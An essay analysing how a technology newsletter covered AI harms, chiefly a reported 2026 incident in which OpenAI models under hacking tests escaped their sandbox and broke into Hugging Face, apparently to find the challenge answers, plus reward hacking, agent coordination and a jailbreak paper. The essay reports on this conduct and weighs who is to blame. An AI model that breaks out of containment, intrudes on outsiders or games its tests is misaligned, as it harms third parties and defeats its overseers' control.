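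The Essex figure is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. It may be slightly too high, since nobody knows who the four people lost in the crowd were. If all four had been correct matches, the error rate would have been 71%. The police figure makes the system look better than it is, because a system that never flagged anyone would have made no mistakes by that measure. Neither figure includes wanted people who walked past the cameras unnoticed.

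The brief rightly said that the police hadn't shared their method, but it didn't explain how the two figures could both be correct, so a reader might have assumed that one side was lying. It mentioned ten trials without adding that the researchers had watched only the last six. It also said the police had commissioned the study, whereas Fussey and Murray called their work independent and externally funded. They had offered the police a right of reply, which the police chose not to use.

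The researchers were less concerned about accuracy than about problems that better software wouldn't have fixed. They thought a court might well find the trials unlawful, because no law explicitly authorized them and the police hadn't properly considered less intrusive alternatives. The watchlists were also a problem, because "wanted" could mean wanted by a court or merely wanted for questioning, and some entries were out of date. The brief opened with the legal warning and ended by welcoming San Francisco's ban on face recognition by public agencies, which at least kept the technology from "authorities with the power to arrest you".

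Another of the magazine's briefs, from February 2020, was about a deepfake, an AI-altered video, that India's ruling party, the BJP, had used in an election campaign. The video made one of the party's own politicians appear to speak a language he hadn't recorded the message in. Voters who didn't know the video was fake had reason to complain, but the politician was presumably happy with it, so it wasn't impersonation in the usual sense.

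### Whom did Jee blame?

Jee's 2025 editions covered harder subjects. In February, one must-read was about Israel's military using AI made by American companies. In December, one was about teenagers using chatbots for mental health support, and another was about Donald Trump's planned order against state AI laws.

The models are only part of the problem in these stories. An army decides how far to trust a machine before acting on its output. Teenagers may talk to a chatbot because they can't get an appointment with a person, in which case a safer chatbot would help but wouldn't shorten the waiting list. The dispute over which government should set the rules would exist even if the models worked perfectly.

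Jee made a similar point about access in MIT Technology Review's edition of 30 July 2026. Chinese students were using AI to choose universities, and she explained that families often pay private coaches for advice that AI companies now offer for free. She didn't say whether the free advice was any good.

Her comments from that summer are the easiest to compare, since several dealt with harm directly.

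| Story | Jee's comment or headline | Whom or what she blamed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chats open to anyone online | OpenAI had a "near-identical issue" in 2025 | AI companies, by implication |
| AI errors in a court transcript | A judge caught a stenographer "allowing" them | The stenographer |
| AI and global digital inequality | Money, infrastructure and talent are pooling in a few places | The concentration of resources |
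| AI-written books for children | "Boomers keep giving their grandkids" them | Grandparents, jokingly |
| The "kill switch" proposal | OpenAI's models "went rogue" | The models |
| OpenAI's hacking agent | OpenAI "only cottoned on" after someone had alerted the FBI | OpenAI |

The comment on the Claude chats was useful because it presented one company's embarrassment as part of a pattern. But the link underneath, "Is a secure AI assistant even possible?", was about a much bigger question. Conversations can become public because of how a company designs its website, but an assistant that follows a stranger's instructions has a problem with the model itself.

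Heaven's lead item on 30 July was about the second kind of problem. It described a paper in which researchers argue that nobody can make large language models fully secure, because of a flaw in how the models identify who is giving them instructions. The researchers got popular models to provide information that their makers had trained them to withhold, including how to make cocaine. If the researchers are right, companies can reduce the risk but not remove it, which makes it more important to limit what an assistant can access.

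Jee included another military story that day, an older feature by Arthur Holland Michel about a European project to link the sensors that find targets to the weapons that fire on them. Michel called it part of "a brutal new calculus of European defense". The excerpt presented the project mainly as a response to Russia and did not say who would be responsible for a mistaken strike.

### Did OpenAI's models go rogue?

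The Hugging Face attack produced the most serious AI safety coverage in any of Jee's editions. According to Heaven's full article in MIT Technology Review, *OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented. But we've been here before* (2026), OpenAI was testing how well some of its newest models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of challenges based on real software flaws. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on his blog that there are 898 of them. The models were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment. Reuters reported that they started trying to get out on 9 July, and by 11 July they had broken into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

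OpenAI said the models had become "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. It called the incident unprecedented. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it expected such incidents to become "more commonplace" as models get better at hacking.

In her kill switch item in MIT Technology Review's 24 July edition, Jee wrote that the models "went rogue", which was common wording. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* quotes *The Hill* using the same phrase and the Associated Press joking that James Cameron, the director of *The Terminator*, "did warn us". Jee may have picked up the phrase from other coverage.

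Her comment on 27 July about the unnoticed "days-long hacking spree" was better. A kill switch is no use if nobody realizes it's time to press it, a weakness that her comment points to but neither edition spelled out. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, made much the same point in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), saying that organizations should be able to spot an AI operating in their network and shut it down fast.

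About a day later, in MIT Technology Review's lead item, Heaven, not Jee, called the attack a case of "human hubris, not rogue AI". But he also wrote that, although he had pushed back against AI scare stories for years, this one had given him "genuine chills".

Heaven argued from the fact that AI systems have long found unexpected ways to reach the goals people set them. In 2016, OpenAI described a system that was learning to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting flags along the course, and the system learned that it could score more by circling and hitting the same three flags than by finishing the race. OpenAI warned then that it is often hard to specify exactly what people want an AI system to do. Heaven concluded that the company "could—and should—have seen this coming".

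This is a strong case against OpenAI because the company had published the warning itself, was testing hacking ability on purpose, and took about ten days to announce that its models were responsible. OpenAI told the magazine that its researchers had properly followed the existing safety procedures, which may clear the researchers but makes the procedures look worse.

Heaven's other conclusion, that the news was "not about rogue AI", is weaker. He argued that the models were pursuing their assigned goal of finding ways to exploit software. But OpenAI had asked them to solve a set of problems in a closed environment, not to steal the solutions from another company. The CoastRunners example doesn't support him either, because AI safety researchers use examples like it to illustrate misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its makers wanted. The behavior that Heaven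 described as nothing new was therefore an alignment failure.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". Jee's phrase was reasonable if the word is used as it is for rogue traders, who are usually trying to make money for the bank, as they were hired to do, but break the rules to do it. Calling them rogue doesn't excuse the bank for failing to supervise them. Many readers will have thought of *The Terminator* instead, but there is no evidence that the models developed a grudge against their makers.

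### The case for blaming OpenAI alone

Other critics went further than Heaven. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident. She also thinks talk of autonomous models suits OpenAI because it makes the products look powerful and shifts responsibility away from the company. *Quick notes on the OpenAI-Hugging face cyberattack* raises the same suspicion about the words "unprecedented" and "state-of-the-art", though it adds that the incident may hold a lesson about misalignment. Common Dreams quotes a critic who objects to the word "rogue" because, in the critic's view, the cause was a faulty reward function (the rule that scores an AI system's behavior during training).

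The suspicion about OpenAI's motives is fair, but it doesn't show that the account was false. Hugging Face had found and reported the intrusion before OpenAI said anything. A faulty reward function is one of the standard explanations for misalignment, so the last objection mostly describes the same problem in different words.

Those who saw an alignment failure didn't generally excuse the company. In *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, Perrigo (2026) described the attack as the kind of "warning shot" AI safety advocates had long worried about, and stressed that OpenAI's staff hadn't directed it and didn't know about it for several days. Platformer pointed to OpenAI's own safety policy, under which the company would "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had adequate safeguards. Platformer asked whether this model qualified,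 and OpenAI didn't answer.

New York University professor Justin Cappos combined the two explanations in the university's *What Went Wrong*. He argued that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless someone trains them not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to add safety controls on their own. This account of the incident seems right to me only if it keeps both explanations, because each suggests a different remedy.

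Tighter test environments and closer monitoring would address the company's failings, which are half of the problem. Addressing the other half would take models that stay within their limits even when nobody enforces them, which matters more as models get better at breaking out.

OpenAI's researchers had deliberately switched off most of the models' safeguards against hacking, as Axios noted, and this is the best argument against reading too much into the attack. The models that the public uses still have their safeguards. But the researchers had to switch them off because a model that refuses to hack can't take a hacking test, and they presumably didn't mean to permit attacks on outsiders. Removing the safeguards against hacking may also have weakened the models' restraint about attacking outsiders, which would be worth knowing before the next test.

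Later evidence made Heaven's July account look incomplete. This wasn't his fault, since he had attributed the account to the two companies. OpenAI presented a fuller timeline in August at Black Hat, a security conference. Schneier (2026), in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face*, called it "really impressive cyberoffense work". The timeline starts on 7 May with a training run for an unreleased model. Willison noticed that OpenAI also mentioned a "reward signal" and concluded that the company had probably been training a model rather than just testing a finished one.

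This strengthens both sides of the case. If the models were earning rewards for solving the challenges, training may have been teaching them to cheat, which is a more serious alignment problem than one odd test result. It would also mean that OpenAI had supervised the training poorly for much longer than the few days Jee mentioned.

The argument over wording continued after OpenAI published its full technical report in late August, together with an independent report from METR, which evaluates AI models. The essay *Models Don't Go Rogue* complained of hundreds of "breathless headlines". Semafor's *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) reported that the agents had built a kind of message board, which led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to call them a "civilization". That word is an exaggeration, but agents that coordinate with each other are harder to dismiss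 than an AI that steers a boat in circles.

### Extinction, alignment and open models

Among ten of Jee's editions from 2023 to 2026, only three deal with people losing control of an AI system. Those three, dated from 24 July to about 28 July 2026, all cover the same attack. None of the ten mentions the risk of AI causing human extinction, or alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

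This doesn't show that Jee thought these subjects unimportant. Ten editions are a small sample, and the newspapers she linked to are less likely to cover a new alignment paper than a lawsuit or a sell-off. The Download also covered related work that summer. Two editions had "Claude's inner workings" in their titles, referring to research on what happens inside a model, though Jee may not have written either.

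The omission did matter in one case. In her top must-read on 27 July, Jee wrote that Silicon Valley's split over Chinese AI "boils down to whether AI models should be open or closed". MIT Technology Review's list also linked to news that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were warning against restrictions on open models, which anyone can download. As Perrigo explained a day later, safety advocates worry about open models because users can sometimes remove the safeguards, and because such models were only about three to six months behind the ones that had attacked Hugging Face. Others defend open models on safety grounds, including the dozens of companies that had just formed an alliance to build open cybersecurity tools. Jee included the companies' warning and, three items further down, the news about OpenAI's hacking agent, but didn't connect the two.
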